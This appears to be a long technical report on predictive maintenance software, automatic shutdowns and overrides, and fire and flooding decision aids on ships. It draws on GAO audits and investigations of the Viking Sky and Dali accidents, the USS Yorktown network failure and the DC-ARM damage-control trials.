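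An earlier trial on another destroyer, USS Mason, went less smoothly. Navy officials told GAO that the crew did not act on the software's prompts during the first demonstration, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. The crew's scepticism was therefore at least partly good oversight. For a second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Officials took this as a sign that the crew had begun to understand the idea, but because the Navy changed both the advice and the training, the result does not show which change mattered. Acting on more prompts is also an improvement only if the prompts are right.

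Early in 2025, Staples expected version 4 to reach one or two more ships that year and a dozen or more a year from 2026. In July 2026, Edwards reported in *Air, Fathom Seek to Transform Navy Maintenance Capabilities* that Fathom5 had joined with Air, formerly called Govini, to offer their software for sale across the Navy. Both that article and WorkBoat's *Air Fathom5 partner on Navy maintenance software* say Fathom5's software is deployed aboard warships, but neither gives the number of ships or any measured results. Military Embedded Systems' *U.S. Navy pushing predictive maintenance, data analytics to improve fleet readiness* (2026) quotes admirals from the submarine and surface forces on their plans to use more data in maintenance. At the time, 17 submarines were in depot maintenance, against a target of 10.

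Other teams are developing forecasting software. Engineers at the Navy's Carderock laboratory demonstrated the digital twin described earlier aboard the Self Defense Test Ship, and Tyer reports that they have kept specialists in the decision process. Charles River Analytics, a contractor, has spent more than eight years on software that forecasts failures, and in January 2026 it was about to put a prototype aboard a ship, according to Seapower's *Charles River Analytics Advancing Predictive Maintenance Capabilities for Naval Systems* (2026). The company wants junior technicians to be able to use the advice without a designer's understanding of the machine. That would help a ship with few experts, but it would also leave the checking to the people least likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

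### Making a compressor fail on purpose

A model that predicts failures needs examples of them, but well-run ships have few failures. Engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Philadelphia have therefore been creating faults in a high-pressure air compressor, a type used throughout the fleet and especially important on submarines. In *NSWCPD Applies AI and Machine Learning to Predictive Machinery Health*, Infanti (2026) describes how they simulated air leaks, restricted the inlet and caused cooling-water problems while sensors recorded the vibration. The engineers compared the recordings with a healthy baseline and reduced thousands of vibration features to ten indicators. According to Colin Dingley, one of the machine learning engineers, the indicators reliably flag common faults in sample data.

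The great advantage of this method is that the engineers caused the leak, so they can tell whether the model found it. But Infanti gives no detection or false alert rates, which a crew would need for the base-rate calculation. The compressor also runs in a chamber that keeps out other noise. On a ship, the same sensors would pick up vibration from nearby machinery and the sea, and a natural fault might develop over months alongside two or three others. Dingley says the next step is to test whether the results hold in real conditions, with more varied data.

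The project does not yet estimate the compressor's remaining useful life. Sherwood Polter, who leads the laboratory's work on machinery health monitoring, calls this a longer-term goal. A model can learn to detect faults from examples of healthy and faulty operation, but to predict a failure date it needs records of how faults grow, preferably all the way to failure. Polter also says that no single model can handle every system on a ship. Success with this compressor would not validate a model for a generator or a fuel pump.

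A submerged submarine cannot send complete vibration recordings ashore, so a small computer near the machine has to analyse the data and pass on only the most important results. The crew can therefore get advice when communications fail, which Babick considers essential for a warship. But an expert ashore may receive the conclusion without the recording needed to check it.

### What the crew can check

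An engineer can check some parts of a forecast far more easily than others. The table applies this to the compressor.

| Possible fault | Useful check | What could mislead the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked air inlet | Look at the filter and measure the pressure on each side of it | The restriction may be further along the pipe |
| Air leak | Listen, apply soapy water, and time how long the compressor takes to fill a tank | A leaking valve inside the compressor has similar effects |
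| Dirty oil cooler | Measure oil and water temperatures with a separate thermometer | Load and seawater temperature affect both |
| Worn bearing | Take a handheld vibration reading and an oil sample | A recent oil change may have removed the metal particles |
| Faulty sensor | Compare it with a calibrated instrument at the same point | A second display may use the same sensor |

Inspection works best for faults that someone can see, hear or reach. It may reveal a loose mounting or a leak that no sensor covers. It is less useful for faults inside a bearing, and opening the machine to look may do more harm than the suspected fault.

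Crews can also check an oil sample, in which metal particles can indicate wear and water can indicate a leaking cooler. A single sample is hard to interpret without earlier ones for comparison, and if the ship has to send it to a laboratory ashore, the result may take days or weeks. Crews can wait that long when checking a 15-week forecast, but not when an alarm gives them five minutes to respond.

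A second instrument with its own sensor is often the quickest check. The Navy has recently made it easier to review machinery data, but this doesn't provide a second sensor reading. *NSWCPD Engineers Create Remote Data Toolset to Revolutionize Fleet Support* (Infanti, 2026) describes software that lets someone aboard a destroyer send up to 48 hours of control system data ashore, where engineers can replay the ship's screens with the alarms and the operators' actions. The replay may show that a temperature rose just after someone closed a valve, but if the temperature sensor was wrong, the replay will show the same wrong temperature. One of the software's developers says the team is "trusting in the integrity of ship system data".

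Robotic inspection can supply measurements that do not come from the machinery controls. In October 2026, *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M* (Simkins, 2026) reported the expansion of a contract for drones, wall-climbing robots and fixed sensors that examine components, decks, welds and hulls. The work began that March with 18 Pacific Fleet ships (Janes, 2026). Gecko claims that its technology identifies repairs up to 50 times faster and more accurately than manual methods. The speed is plausible for a large steel surface, but the claim does not cover how well anyone can forecast a pump failure.

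None of these checks can directly confirm a failure date. An engineer may find that the bearing is worn and still not know whether it will last 15 weeks. However, the crew can test the forecast before the bearing fails. If vibration is 4 millimetres per second and the model predicts a rise of 0.2 a week, it should reach about 4.4 in two weeks. A handheld reading of 5 would mean that the bearing is deteriorating faster than predicted, and 4.0 would be a reason to postpone the work and measure again. This takes little effort, and the crew can repeat it until they trust the trend or abandon it.

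*The evolution of Surface Fleet maintenance management* (Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, 2026) reports that the force now uses maintenance records and inspection results to choose which jobs supervisors spot-check on each ship. Systems that show signs of trouble get more checks, often within a week. This uses supervisors' time better than checking everything equally. But if the records miss a problem, spot checks based on them may miss it too, so it would be wise to choose some at random.

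### Commercial ships and their surveyors

On merchant ships, classification societies provide an outside check. They normally require a surveyor to examine each important machine about once every five years, often after the crew has opened it. They also approve condition monitoring schemes, in which records of vibration, oil analysis and performance can replace some of that dismantling. The International Association of Classification Societies sets common terms for these schemes in requirement Z27. The owner needs baseline readings and limits for each machine. A surveyor audits the scheme every year and can still ask for a machine to be opened.

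The surveyor reviews the shipowner's whole method, usually long after any particular alert. An annual audit may uncover missing readings, an instrument that needs calibration or a trend that nobody acted on, but it will not help an engineer decide whether to stop a compressor tonight. The surveyor's audit and the engineer's check work well together because the surveyor has no reason to defend past decisions and the engineer has access to the machine.

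The commercial savings that GAO cites come from trucks, trains and aircraft. Industry sources say that predictive maintenance reduced roadside breakdowns of trucks by 20% and saved between $2,000 and $12,500 per truck each year. Railways may save 8% to 10% of annual maintenance costs, and one company estimated that airlines had 30% to 50% fewer disruptions. These figures come from industries and companies that use or sell the technology. They are also weak evidence about ships, where a technician cannot drive out to the breakdown and a standby pump may be only a few metres away.

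An independent trial at sea would compare similar ships with and without the software over several years. It would count failures, running hours and all labour, including time spent on false alerts. Without comparison ships, an owner who installed the software during a major overhaul might credit it with improvements that came from the new parts.

### Needless work and missed failures

Repairing a machine early uses time and parts, and may introduce a new fault such as a damaged seal, a misaligned shaft or a defective part. In a 1978 study of airliner components for the US Department of Defense, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap found that 68% were most likely to fail just after installation, after which the risk settled at a roughly constant level. Replacing a sound component of that kind exposes the machine to the early risk again for no benefit. Ship machinery may follow a different pattern,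 but the study is a good reason not to assume that replacement is the safe choice.

Consider the invented fleet again, with its 1.8 true and 9.9 false alerts. Suppose each failure costs 50 hours of work. Replacing a part takes 6 hours and has a 2% chance of causing a fault that costs another 50 hours, so the average cost is

6 + (0.02 × 50) = 7 hours

If the crew replaces the part after every alert, it spends about 82 hours to avoid 90 hours of repairs, a net saving of about 8 hours. If it first spends an hour on the independent check described earlier for each alert, it replaces parts on only about two machines. The checks and replacements then take about 27 hours and avoid 81 hours of repairs, a net saving of about 54 hours.

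However, the check wrongly clears some machines that are about to fail, so the crew misses an average of 0.38 of the two failures, compared with 0.2 if they act on every alert. Hours of work are also a poor measure of a failure that leaves the ship without steering in a narrow channel. When a failure could be that serious, the master may reasonably want the work done even if the alert is probably false, preferably in port and with a tested standby available. If a compressor has two working spares, the engineers can wait and take more readings.

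A model may also make more mistakes when they matter most. Babick warns that a model trained on peacetime steaming could give dangerously inaccurate recommendations when a warship drives its machinery much harder in combat. The software might flag healthy machines because they are running hotter than usual, or predict months of life for a bearing that will last days at full power. Before relying on a forecast, the crew should know the range of speeds and loads in the data behind it.

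Correct advice to replace a part may be useless if no spare is available. Military units usually return a worn part for repair when they get a replacement, but with predictive maintenance they need the replacement while the old part is still in service. GAO found that this can increase demand for spares, at least in the short term. The Pacific Fleet's surface force uses machine learning to sort sailors' notes on why they delayed maintenance into categories such as missing parts and lack of people. In one case, seemingly separate delays on several ships had a common cause in the supply system. A crew at sea without the part can still use a forecast, for example by running the machine less or shifting its work to a standby.

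### Why feedback misleads

If the crew replaces a part before it fails, nobody finds out when it would have failed. When the software predicts ten failures and the crew replaces all ten parts, no failures follow, whether all the predictions were right or all were wrong.

Fathom5 uses the opinions of sailors on Fitzgerald about whether its recommendations are accurate and relevant to help improve its software. Those opinions can reveal obvious mistakes, such as advice to repair a machine that the crew has already removed. But if the crew accepts a plausible recommendation and the developer records it as correct, the model learns which recommendations sailors will accept, and those may not match the machines that will fail.

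Rejected advice provides better evidence than accepted advice because the part stays in service, where the crew can see whether it fails. But crews reject the recommendations they find least convincing, so a developer who used only these cases would underestimate the model. Using only accepted cases would probably lead the developer to overestimate it.

Examining the old part is the most practical way to check a prediction after a replacement. If the software predicted a bearing failure, a technician can cut the bearing open and look for cracks or wear. Finding neither is strong evidence that the alert was false. Wear supports the diagnosis but doesn't establish when the bearing would have failed, because a bearing can run for a long time with some wear. The crew could also keep a less important machine running under close observation, as long as its failure would be safe and inexpensive.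 Test rigs ashore can run parts until they break.

The same problem makes it hard to assess failures that the military says it has avoided. The Navy and Marine Corps told GAO that finding faulty helicopter components early had prevented an estimated 29 emergency landings. Some of those components were cracked or contaminated, so the faults were real, but the number of landings prevented cannot be observed. The evidence is stronger for the Navy's F/A-18 jets and related aircraft, whose crews had been suffering from problems such as lack of oxygen. The Navy reports that these episodes fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive maintenance tool in 2019. The episodes could be counted before and after, although other changes in the same period may account for part of the fall.

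### How the armed services measure success

The Department of Defense first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services' limited experience had produced some promising examples, but that they generally lacked ways to measure the results. An earlier audit by the department's Inspector General found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

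The Navy was an exception because it had specific measures for its pilot projects. It wanted to cut reactive maintenance on its destroyers from 55% of the total in 2021 to 38% in 2025, cut preventive maintenance from 45% to 38%, and raise predictive maintenance from zero to 24%. Officials reasoned that unplanned work costs more and disrupts operations.

These percentages can improve without preventing a single failure. Suppose a crew does 55 reactive and 45 preventive jobs, then adds 20 predictive jobs on healthy parts. Of the 120 jobs, 46% are now reactive and 17% are predictive. The crew would have beaten both of the Navy's goals for 2022, which were 48% reactive and 9% predictive.

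The Navy has since adopted better measures. In October 2024 the Naval Sea Systems Command issued a plan for predictive maintenance on ships, following a similar plan for aircraft the year before. GAO reports that the measures in these plans include labour hours for scheduled and unscheduled work and the average time between failures. In April 2025 the Navy issued guidance on reporting results annually, and has built a dashboard to display them. By January 2026 GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented, but those on metrics for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps were still open.

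Time between failures is a better measure than shares of work because it depends on actual failures. It needs to be read alongside labour hours, since a crew can also lengthen it by replacing parts much too often. Neither measure shows how many failures came without warning. The Navy could find out by having crews record in every equipment failure report whether and when the software had raised an alert.

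## Automatic control, shutdown and override in propulsion and electrical power

The automation that controls propulsion and electrical power usually acts without waiting for approval, because the lights may go out within a second when a generator fails. A predicted bearing failure, by contrast, can leave the crew weeks to decide what to do. The crew oversees this automation mostly in advance, when engineers decide which functions to leave in automatic, or afterwards, when they recover whatever has stopped. During the event, they may have a few seconds to press a button.

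### Three layers of control

The lowest layer controls speed. A governor measures how fast an engine is turning and gives it more fuel when the load slows it down. In a generator, speed also determines the frequency of the electricity:

frequency = revolutions per minute × pairs of magnetic poles ÷ 60

A generator with five pairs of poles produces 60 cycles per second at 720 revolutions per minute. If it runs short of fuel and slows to 690, the frequency falls to 57.5, and the motors it supplies slow down too. Generators on the same switchboard have to turn in step, so each one must be synchronised, or matched to the others, before it connects.

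Power management, the next layer, controls the generators as a group. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) lists the functions of one such system, aboard the cruise ship Viking Sky. It started and stopped generators as demand changed, synchronised them and divided the load between them. It also limited the power of the propulsion motors so that they could not overload the plant. If a generator failed, the system could shed load by cutting off less important equipment.

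A separate safety system protects each engine. On Viking Sky's generators, falling oil pressure first triggered an alarm, then a reduction in the engine's load, and finally a shutdown if the pressure stayed critically low for four seconds. A protective shutdown like this automatically stops a machine to prevent damage to it, even if the ship needs that machine at the time.

### Saving the engine or saving the ship

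An engine running without oil pressure can quickly ruin its bearings and become useless to the ship. But the safety system measures only pressures, temperatures and speeds, and does not detect rocks or bridges, so it will stop an engine in a narrow channel just as it would in mid-ocean.

An override is a human action that cancels or blocks what the automation does or recommends. SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, requires automation to warn the officer on the bridge before the propulsion slows or shuts down, with enough time to assess the situation and a chance to intervene. It makes an exception for faults that would soon destroy the machinery, such as overspeed.

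The crew of the container ship Dali, which brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, could cancel some automatic main engine shutdowns but not others. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), nobody aboard could cancel a shutdown for overspeed or low oil pressure. The crew had to correct the fault first. They could cancel a shutdown for low cooling water pressure, but only within six seconds of the alarm and only at the station controlling the engine at the time, which might be the bridge or the engine control room. The engine would then have kept running at 40% of its rated speed, or about "slow ahead".

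This arrangement is a veto mode, in which the system acts unless a person stops it within a set time. To use the veto well, the person has to know whether the reading is accurate, how long the engine can run in that condition, and what the ship would lose if the engine stopped. An override is worth using if the engine will probably last longer than the ship needs it.

Nobody can work all this out in six seconds. The engine maker can estimate in advance how long the engine will run without its cooling pumps, and before entering a channel the master and chief engineer can agree which shutdowns they would cancel. Someone then has to stand by the control that cancels those shutdowns.

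### Viking Sky: three engines short of oil

On 23 March 2019, Viking Sky was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast. The ship was diesel-electric, with four generators, one of which had been out of action for a week because its turbocharger had failed. The other three were running, which left none on standby.

All three engines were short of lubricating oil. Each drew its oil through a pipe from a shallow tank underneath, and when the ship rolled, the oil could move away from the pipe and let air into it.

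The low-level alarm for generator DG4 sounded four times between 05:02 and 09:04 that morning. The engineers on watch acknowledged it each time, and it cleared within a minute. The interim report on the accident, quoted in gCaptain's *Viking River Cruise Ship and Chemical Tanker Collide Near Antwerp*, counted 18 alarms over the same period, but it also included low-volume alarms, which may explain the difference.

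The engineers had some reason to distrust these alarms. The level sensors could measure up to 15 metres of water, but the oil was only about half a metre deep, so their uncertainty was at least 3.3%, compared with 0.1% over the full range. When a sensor disagreed with the sounding tape (a measuring tape lowered into the tank), crew members and service engineers had adjusted a setting until the two matched, which made the reading correct at that oil level but wrong at others. On the day of the accident, the tape showed 3.0 cubic metres in DG4's tank and the sensor showed 1.9.

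One of the engineers checked the oil levels independently that same morning with a sounding tape, and they went into the noon report as normal. The measurements were probably about right, but they didn't reveal that the oil was too low because nobody aboard had a reliable minimum to compare them with. The tank for DG1 had held 5.3 cubic metres when the shipyard delivered the ship, and it now held 3.1. The management company had never told the crews of Viking Sky and its sister ships how much oil the tanks needed, and engineers had lowered the alarm limits over time.

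At 13:17 the crew logged the heavy-weather checklist as complete. One item was to optimise the oil levels, but nobody had added oil since the ship left Tromsø two days earlier.

### From the first shutdown to the first propeller

At 13:37, DG4's oil pressure dropped and the automation reduced its load. The engineer on watch acknowledged the alarms, which again cleared within a minute. At 13:45, DG4 shut down, and DG2 followed a few seconds later. This left only DG1, which could supply 5,040 kilowatts, or 30% of the capacity that had been running. When the ship slowed to less than 6 knots, another automatic system retracted the stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling. The ship then rolled more heavily, which made the oil pipes even more likely to draw in air.

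The engineers restarted DG2 at 13:56. Less than three minutes later it stopped again, together with DG1, and the ship blacked out. The blackout set off the roughly 1,000 alarms described earlier, with nothing to separate the critical ones from the rest.

The emergency generator was supplying power within about 20 seconds, but not enough to drive the ship. The automatic blackout recovery could not help because it relied on a standby generator. The crew had practised blackout recovery only with a standby generator available.

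The engineers concentrated on restarting the engines before they knew why the engines had stopped. They began to pump in oil about 14 minutes after the blackout, although the low-pressure messages had been on their screens since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout. Once an engine had enough oil, someone still had to reset the alarm beside it, start it there and then reset the alarm again in the control room. Several attempts failed because the engineers did these steps in the wrong order.

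The crew connected the first generator about 24 minutes after the blackout and needed 9 more minutes to get any propulsion. After 39 minutes both propulsion motors were working, and the ship was within its own length of running aground. The investigators could not fully explain why refilling took so long to begin. NSIA therefore recommended that ships' recorders capture sound in the engine control room, as they already do on the bridge.

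The crew still had to manage automatic stops. When the waves lifted the propellers out of the water, the motors sped up and their overspeed protection could shut them down. The chief engineer took manual control of the motors to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset the protection whenever it tripped.

An override would probably have made this accident worse. Running the generators without oil might have wrecked their bearings, and the crew could not then have restarted them. The protective shutdowns caused the blackout, but they also preserved the engines that later moved the ship away from the rocks. All three generators were running again that evening. The crew had a better chance to intervene at 13:37, when DG4 was still running and an engineer could have topped up its oil.

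### The dispute over whether the ship complied

The investigators concluded that Viking Sky's oil tanks did not comply with SOLAS, which requires machinery to work when a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees at the same time. The tanks were only 60% to 68% as high as the engine maker's recommendations implied. The shipyard, Lloyd's Register and the research institute SINTEF Ocean each ran simulations and found conditions within the SOLAS limits in which a tank's suction pipe would probably draw in air. At the first shutdown, the ship was rolling only about 10 degrees and pitching about 1 degree.

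The investigators also concluded that the ship should not have left Tromsø with a generator out of action. Under the Safe Return to Port rules, a passenger ship like Viking Sky must be able to get back to port after a fire or flood disables one of its engine rooms. Without that generator, Viking Sky lacked the power to meet this requirement.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates ships under the Norwegian flag, rejects the finding about the tanks. It argues that their design complies with SOLAS and that the engines failed because the tanks held too little oil. The company has kept more oil in the tanks since the accident, and the authority points out that no ship operated this way has lost oil pressure or blacked out. It also argues that the point about Safe Return to Port does not apply, because a fourth engine equally short of oil would probably have stopped too.

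The years without a failure are good evidence that more oil helps in ordinary service, but they do not show what would happen at the angles specified in the rule. The engine maker, MAN, has reported no irregularities since the change but told the investigators that this did not mean the risk of drawing in air had gone. The authority also has a stake in the answer, because Lloyd's Register approved the design on its behalf.

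The two sides disagree less about the fourth generator than they appear to. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority accepts that all four engines might have stopped. But the rule exists for fires and floods, so a ship can break it even if the violation did not cause this blackout. The dispute about the tanks matters more for the engineers. If the investigators are right, even a crew that follows the new filling instructions does not know how far the ship can roll before its engines stop.

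### Dali: a healthy engine stops

Dali's generators fed a high-voltage switchboard, which supplied a low-voltage one through a transformer. The low-voltage side ran the lights, the steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine. At 01:25 on 26 March 2024, the ship was leaving Baltimore at about 9 knots, with its bow less than a kilometre from the Francis Scott Key Bridge, when a signal wire lost contact in the high-voltage switchboard. A label around the end of the wire had prevented the installer from pushing it all the way into its terminal. The loss of signal opened a breaker, and the low-voltage side lost power.

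Eight seconds later the main engine stopped, although there was nothing wrong with it. Its cooling pumps had lost power, so the water pressure fell and the safety system shut the engine down as designed. To cancel the shutdown, someone on the bridge would have had to pick out one alarm among many during a blackout and press the right button within six seconds. The NTSB considered this unrealistic.

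The shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, told investigators that it had intended the override for false alarms and sensor errors. The owner who ordered the engine wanted it to meet the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required the shutdown. A later owner chose another society, ABS, which did not require the shutdown but allowed it with an override. The builder kept the shutdown and made it possible to cancel. The engine's designer had never specified or encouraged it.

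If someone had cancelled the shutdown, the engine could have kept turning slowly for up to 116 seconds, until the ship's second blackout. That is about half the time between the shutdown and the collision. The propeller would have pushed water past the rudder, which the crew could move again once they had restored power to the steering pumps. It is uncertain whether this would have been enough for the ship to miss the bridge.

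### Automation the crew was not using

Working in near darkness, an electrician found the open breakers and closed them by hand, restoring low-voltage power after 58 seconds. The NTSB called the response timely. The ship had a spare transformer that would have connected itself in about 10 seconds if the breakers had been in automatic mode, but they were in manual. Neither the operating company, the shipbuilder nor ABS had set a rule about which mode to use.

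A problem with the fuel supply caused the second blackout. For at least seven months, the crew had used a flushing pump, designed for cleaning out fuel pipes during maintenance, to supply fuel to two of the generators. The proper pumps came in pairs and restarted automatically when power returned. The flushing pump had no backup, and someone had to restart it two decks below the control room. The crew believed that the proper pumps and their pipes contained the wrong fuel, and possibly bacterial growth, and that cleaning them would take several days.

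When the first blackout stopped the flushing pump, the two running generators began to run short of fuel. About two minutes later they slowed and the frequency dropped. The power management system started a standby generator but disconnected the two failing generators before the standby was ready, so both switchboards lost power. The standby generator connected three seconds later, but the electrician took another half minute to restore power to the low-voltage side.

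| Automatic function | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the spare transformer | Restore low-voltage power in about 10 seconds | The breakers were in manual, and the electrician took 58 seconds |
| Restart of the fuel pumps | Resume the fuel supply when power returned | An engineer restarted the flushing pump almost three minutes after the first blackout |
| Start of the emergency generator | Supply emergency power within 45 seconds | It took 70 seconds, because a switch was slow to register that an air damper had opened |

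Automatic breakers would not have prevented either blackout, but they would have given the crew more time to restart the engine. The main engine's cooling pumps were set to restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, and the second blackout came 124 seconds after the first. The time available with the pumps running was therefore

manual breakers: 124 − 58 − 45 = 21 seconds

automatic breakers: 124 − 10 − 45 = 69 seconds

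Even 69 seconds is little time to restart a large ship's engine, and the second blackout would probably have stopped it again. If the proper fuel pumps had also been in use, the second blackout would probably not have happened.

The ship struck the bridge at 01:29, killing six highway workers on it. The flushing pump had caused a blackout in port the day before. Synergy, the operating company, could monitor the ship's equipment remotely, spoke to the crew at least daily and inspected the ship regularly, but its managers did not know how the crew was using the pump. While the power stays on, a flushing pump can deliver fuel at the right pressure, so the readings may look normal. An inspector therefore has to ask which pump is running and what will happen when it loses power.

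On both ships, automation stopped engines that the crew urgently needed. On Dali, the crew had also left useful automation switched off or worked around it. Viking Sky's crew had left the blackout recovery on but made it useless by sailing without a spare generator. Giving crews more power to overrule machines is therefore not enough. Before a ship enters confined waters, someone should check that each automatic recovery function is switched on and has the equipment it needs, such as a spare generator or a pump that can restart.

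### USS Yorktown and the shared network

Software with no direct role in running an engine can still stop it. In September 1997 the cruiser USS Yorktown, which the US Navy was using to test whether automation could reduce crews, lost propulsion off Virginia after someone entered a zero in a database. A program tried to divide by the zero, and the error brought down the network that linked the ship's control consoles.

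Accounts of what followed conflict. In 1998 the trade newspaper Government Computer News reported that the Navy had towed the ship to port, citing a civilian engineer, Anthony DiGiorgio. He later denied saying this, but the newspaper stood by its story. Navy officials said the ship had no propulsion for about 2 hours and 45 minutes, and its captain said it returned under its own power. Critics also blamed the Windows NT operating system, although the division by zero happened in a program running on it. The tow is doubtful, but the Navy acknowledged that the engineering network had failed.

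### Software that adjusts the plant for itself

Optimising software adds a fourth layer above the three described earlier. It sets targets, such as propeller speed, the number of generators running or the battery charging rate, and the older controls carry them out. Some of this software only gives advice, for example on the speed that would use the least fuel.

Other products change the settings themselves. FuelOpt, developed by the Swedish company Lean Marine, adjusts the propulsion to hold a speed, power or rate of fuel use that the crew has chosen. HiNAS Control, from the South Korean company Avikus, can control a ship's course and speed. In 2022, Avikus said that an earlier version had steered the gas carrier Prism Courage for about 10,000 kilometres on a single voyage and improved its fuel efficiency by about 7%. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error,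 is harder to use on a ship's power plant because errors could cause blackouts, so researchers train and test such controllers mainly in simulation.

An optimiser needs firm limits because the cheapest way to run a plant often leaves it less able to survive a failure. Suppose Viking Sky needs 9,000 kilowatts. DG1 and DG2 can supply 11,760 together, so they would run at about 77% of capacity. Adding DG4 raises the total to 16,800 and lowers the load to about 54%. Diesel engines generally use less fuel per unit of electricity at the higher load, so an optimiser that aimed only to save fuel would stop DG4. If DG2 then failed, DG1 could supply only 5,040 kilowatts, and the power management system would have to shed 3,960 almost instantly to avoid a blackout. If DG2 failed with all three running, the other two could supply 10,080, enough for the whole load.

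The designer can prevent this by allowing only combinations that satisfy

running capacity − largest running generator ≥ load the ship must keep

In open water, the ship might be able to do without air conditioning and much of its propulsion. In a channel, it should keep enough power to steer and manoeuvre.

Even this limit would not have protected Viking Sky, because all three running generators were short of oil. The formula accounts for the number of generators but not for a fault they share.

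More capable software might have detected the danger. Viking Sky's fuel efficiency system, Eniram, recorded how far the ship rolled. After the accident, SINTEF Ocean ran a simulation using those records and the estimated oil level, and found that DG4's pipe had probably drawn in air. A program aboard could have combined the same kinds of information during the voyage, but it would have depended on unreliable level sensors, and nobody had calculated how far the ship could safely roll at each oil level. A model trained on the ship's alarm logs would also have had the problem described earlier, since the engineers had acknowledged the low-oil alarms without adding oil.

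An optimiser does not need authority to change shutdown limits, cancel protective shutdowns or move breakers out of automatic to save fuel, and it should not have that authority. The crew should be able to disconnect it with a single action. The older controls should keep the plant running if the optimiser crashes, unlike the consoles on Yorktown. Engineers can test this in port by disconnecting the optimiser from the network, feeding it a frozen sensor reading and then stopping a generator.

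## How decision aids for fire and flooding work

Decision aids for fire and flooding combine automatic action with advice. They may close a valve or start a spray on their own, but they can only recommend sending people towards a fire. Automation in a ship's power plant, by contrast, usually acts first and leaves the engineers to restore whatever has stopped. A decision aid first detects the damage, then finds its location and extent, predicts how it will spread, ranks the possible actions, carries them out or recommends them, and updates its assessment as crew members report what they see.

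### Damage control by voice and paper

Dutch warships still did most of this by hand in 2018, according to Geertsma's *Integration of Battle Damage Repair management in an Integrated Mission Management System*. After a hit, everyone available for damage control searched the ship room by room, which took about ten minutes. They reported by voice, and other people marked fires and floods on paper deck plans and broken equipment on laminated cards. The command team generally learned 10 to 30 minutes late which systems still worked. Some damage gets worse faster than that. If a pipe broke in the chilled water system, which cools the sensors and weapons, the water would probably have drained away before anyone found the break.

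A group of Dutch officers who had all run damage control at sea estimated how 14 people in a frigate's damage control organisation spent their time. They put gathering and passing on information at about 60% of the time and decision-making at about 10%. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a shared electronic plan of the ship would help a good deal even if it gave no advice.

### From a sensor reading to an order

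Detection relies on heat, smoke and water sensors. An explosion may destroy these sensors, so a failed sensor is also evidence of damage. One way to find the extent of the damage is to group adjoining compartments whose sensors have failed or give abnormal readings. However, a cut cable can cause the same sensor failures as a fire.

Prediction can be as simple as a timetable. Williams, Farley and colleagues (2003), in *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report*, planned a series of US Navy fire trials on the assumption that a compartment hit by a missile may reach flashover, when nearly everything in it that can burn is alight, within 5 minutes. The fire may then ignite material on the deck above within another 5 minutes, and material behind a side bulkhead within another 9:

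deck above: 5 + 5 = 10 minutes

next compartment: 5 + 9 = 14 minutes

Before then, the crew needs a fire boundary, a set of decks and bulkheads around the fire that are kept cool with hoses or fixed sprays. The trials' targets were 9 minutes for the boundary above the fire and 13 minutes for those beside it. If there are too few people to cover every side, they usually cool the deck above first.

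Many aids recommend actions from lists that experts wrote in advance. Dutch crews call these kill cards, and their software sorts them by the compartment's position and by whether the problem is fire, flooding or energy. A card might say which circuits to cut and which ventilation to close. An officer can read the card in port and correct it, which is an advantage over a model that produces a new plan each time. But whoever wrote the card had an intact ship in mind, so following it may lead the crew to a valve that no longer exists. The order of the list also depends on what the captain wants. The system in the US trials had one setting for saving the ship and another for keeping it able to fight.

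Some actions are too urgent and too routine to wait for anyone. The fire main, the pipe that supplies hoses and sprays throughout the ship, is the best example, because a break in it floods compartments and leaves the hoses dry. Software can find the break by adding up the flow in each section:

missing water = flow in − flow out through known outlets

If 60 litres of water a second enter a section of pipe and open hoses account for 20, the other 40 are probably leaking through a hole. The software closes the valves on either side of the break. This also cuts off the hose connections between those valves, so the crew has to know which ones no longer work. Dutch researchers have extended the idea to cooling and electrical systems. Their software isolates the damage, then searches for another route to equipment that has lost its supply.

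### The trials aboard ex-USS Shadwell

The US Navy tested a complete system of this kind in September 2001 under its Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) program. The test took place aboard ex-USS Shadwell, a retired landing ship in Mobile, Alabama, that the Navy used for full-scale fire research. The team had arranged the forward part of the ship to resemble a modern destroyer, and people from the fleet and its training centres did the damage control.

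Five peacetime tests used small fires and harmless sources of smoke such as welding. Four wartime tests each simulated a missile hit on the communications centre that opened holes into the combat information centre above and a machinery room below. The fires were real, and temperatures under the ceiling of the communications centre passed 500°C. The team also burst the fire main in three of these tests and flooded a machinery space in two.

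Some sensors measured temperature, smoke density and fire main pressure, and others showed whether each door was open, closed or fully secured. There were also 34 cameras covering rooms and passageways. To imitate battle damage, the team cut off the data from the rooms the missile had hit and corrupted the data from some neighbouring rooms, either adding random errors of up to 50% or multiplying the readings by random numbers between −50 and 50.

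A water mist system sprayed fine droplets at high pressure and had two main modes. In boundary cooling, it stayed ready until a room reached 60°C and then sprayed about 30% of the time. In fire suppression, it sprayed continuously until the room cooled to 50°C or people inside asked for it to stop. The fire main had 17 isolation valves, eight of them with their own pressure sensors and processors so they could close off a break even if the central computer failed. In these tests, the central computer isolated each break in between 57 and 98 seconds.

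The supervisory control system identified which compartments the missile had damaged, controlled the mist and the fire main automatically, and showed the damage control officer a plan of the ship with a list of recommended actions. The officer decided whether to clear smoke from the passageways, where to send people with hoses and when to attack the fire, and could override the automatic systems.

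Williams and colleagues write that this system used temperature thresholds, the condition of its sensors and a forecast of the missile's damage. The only machine learning in the trials was in an early-warning fire detector, which used a neural network to calculate the probability of a fire from several sensors' readings. The team used the detector only in the peacetime tests.

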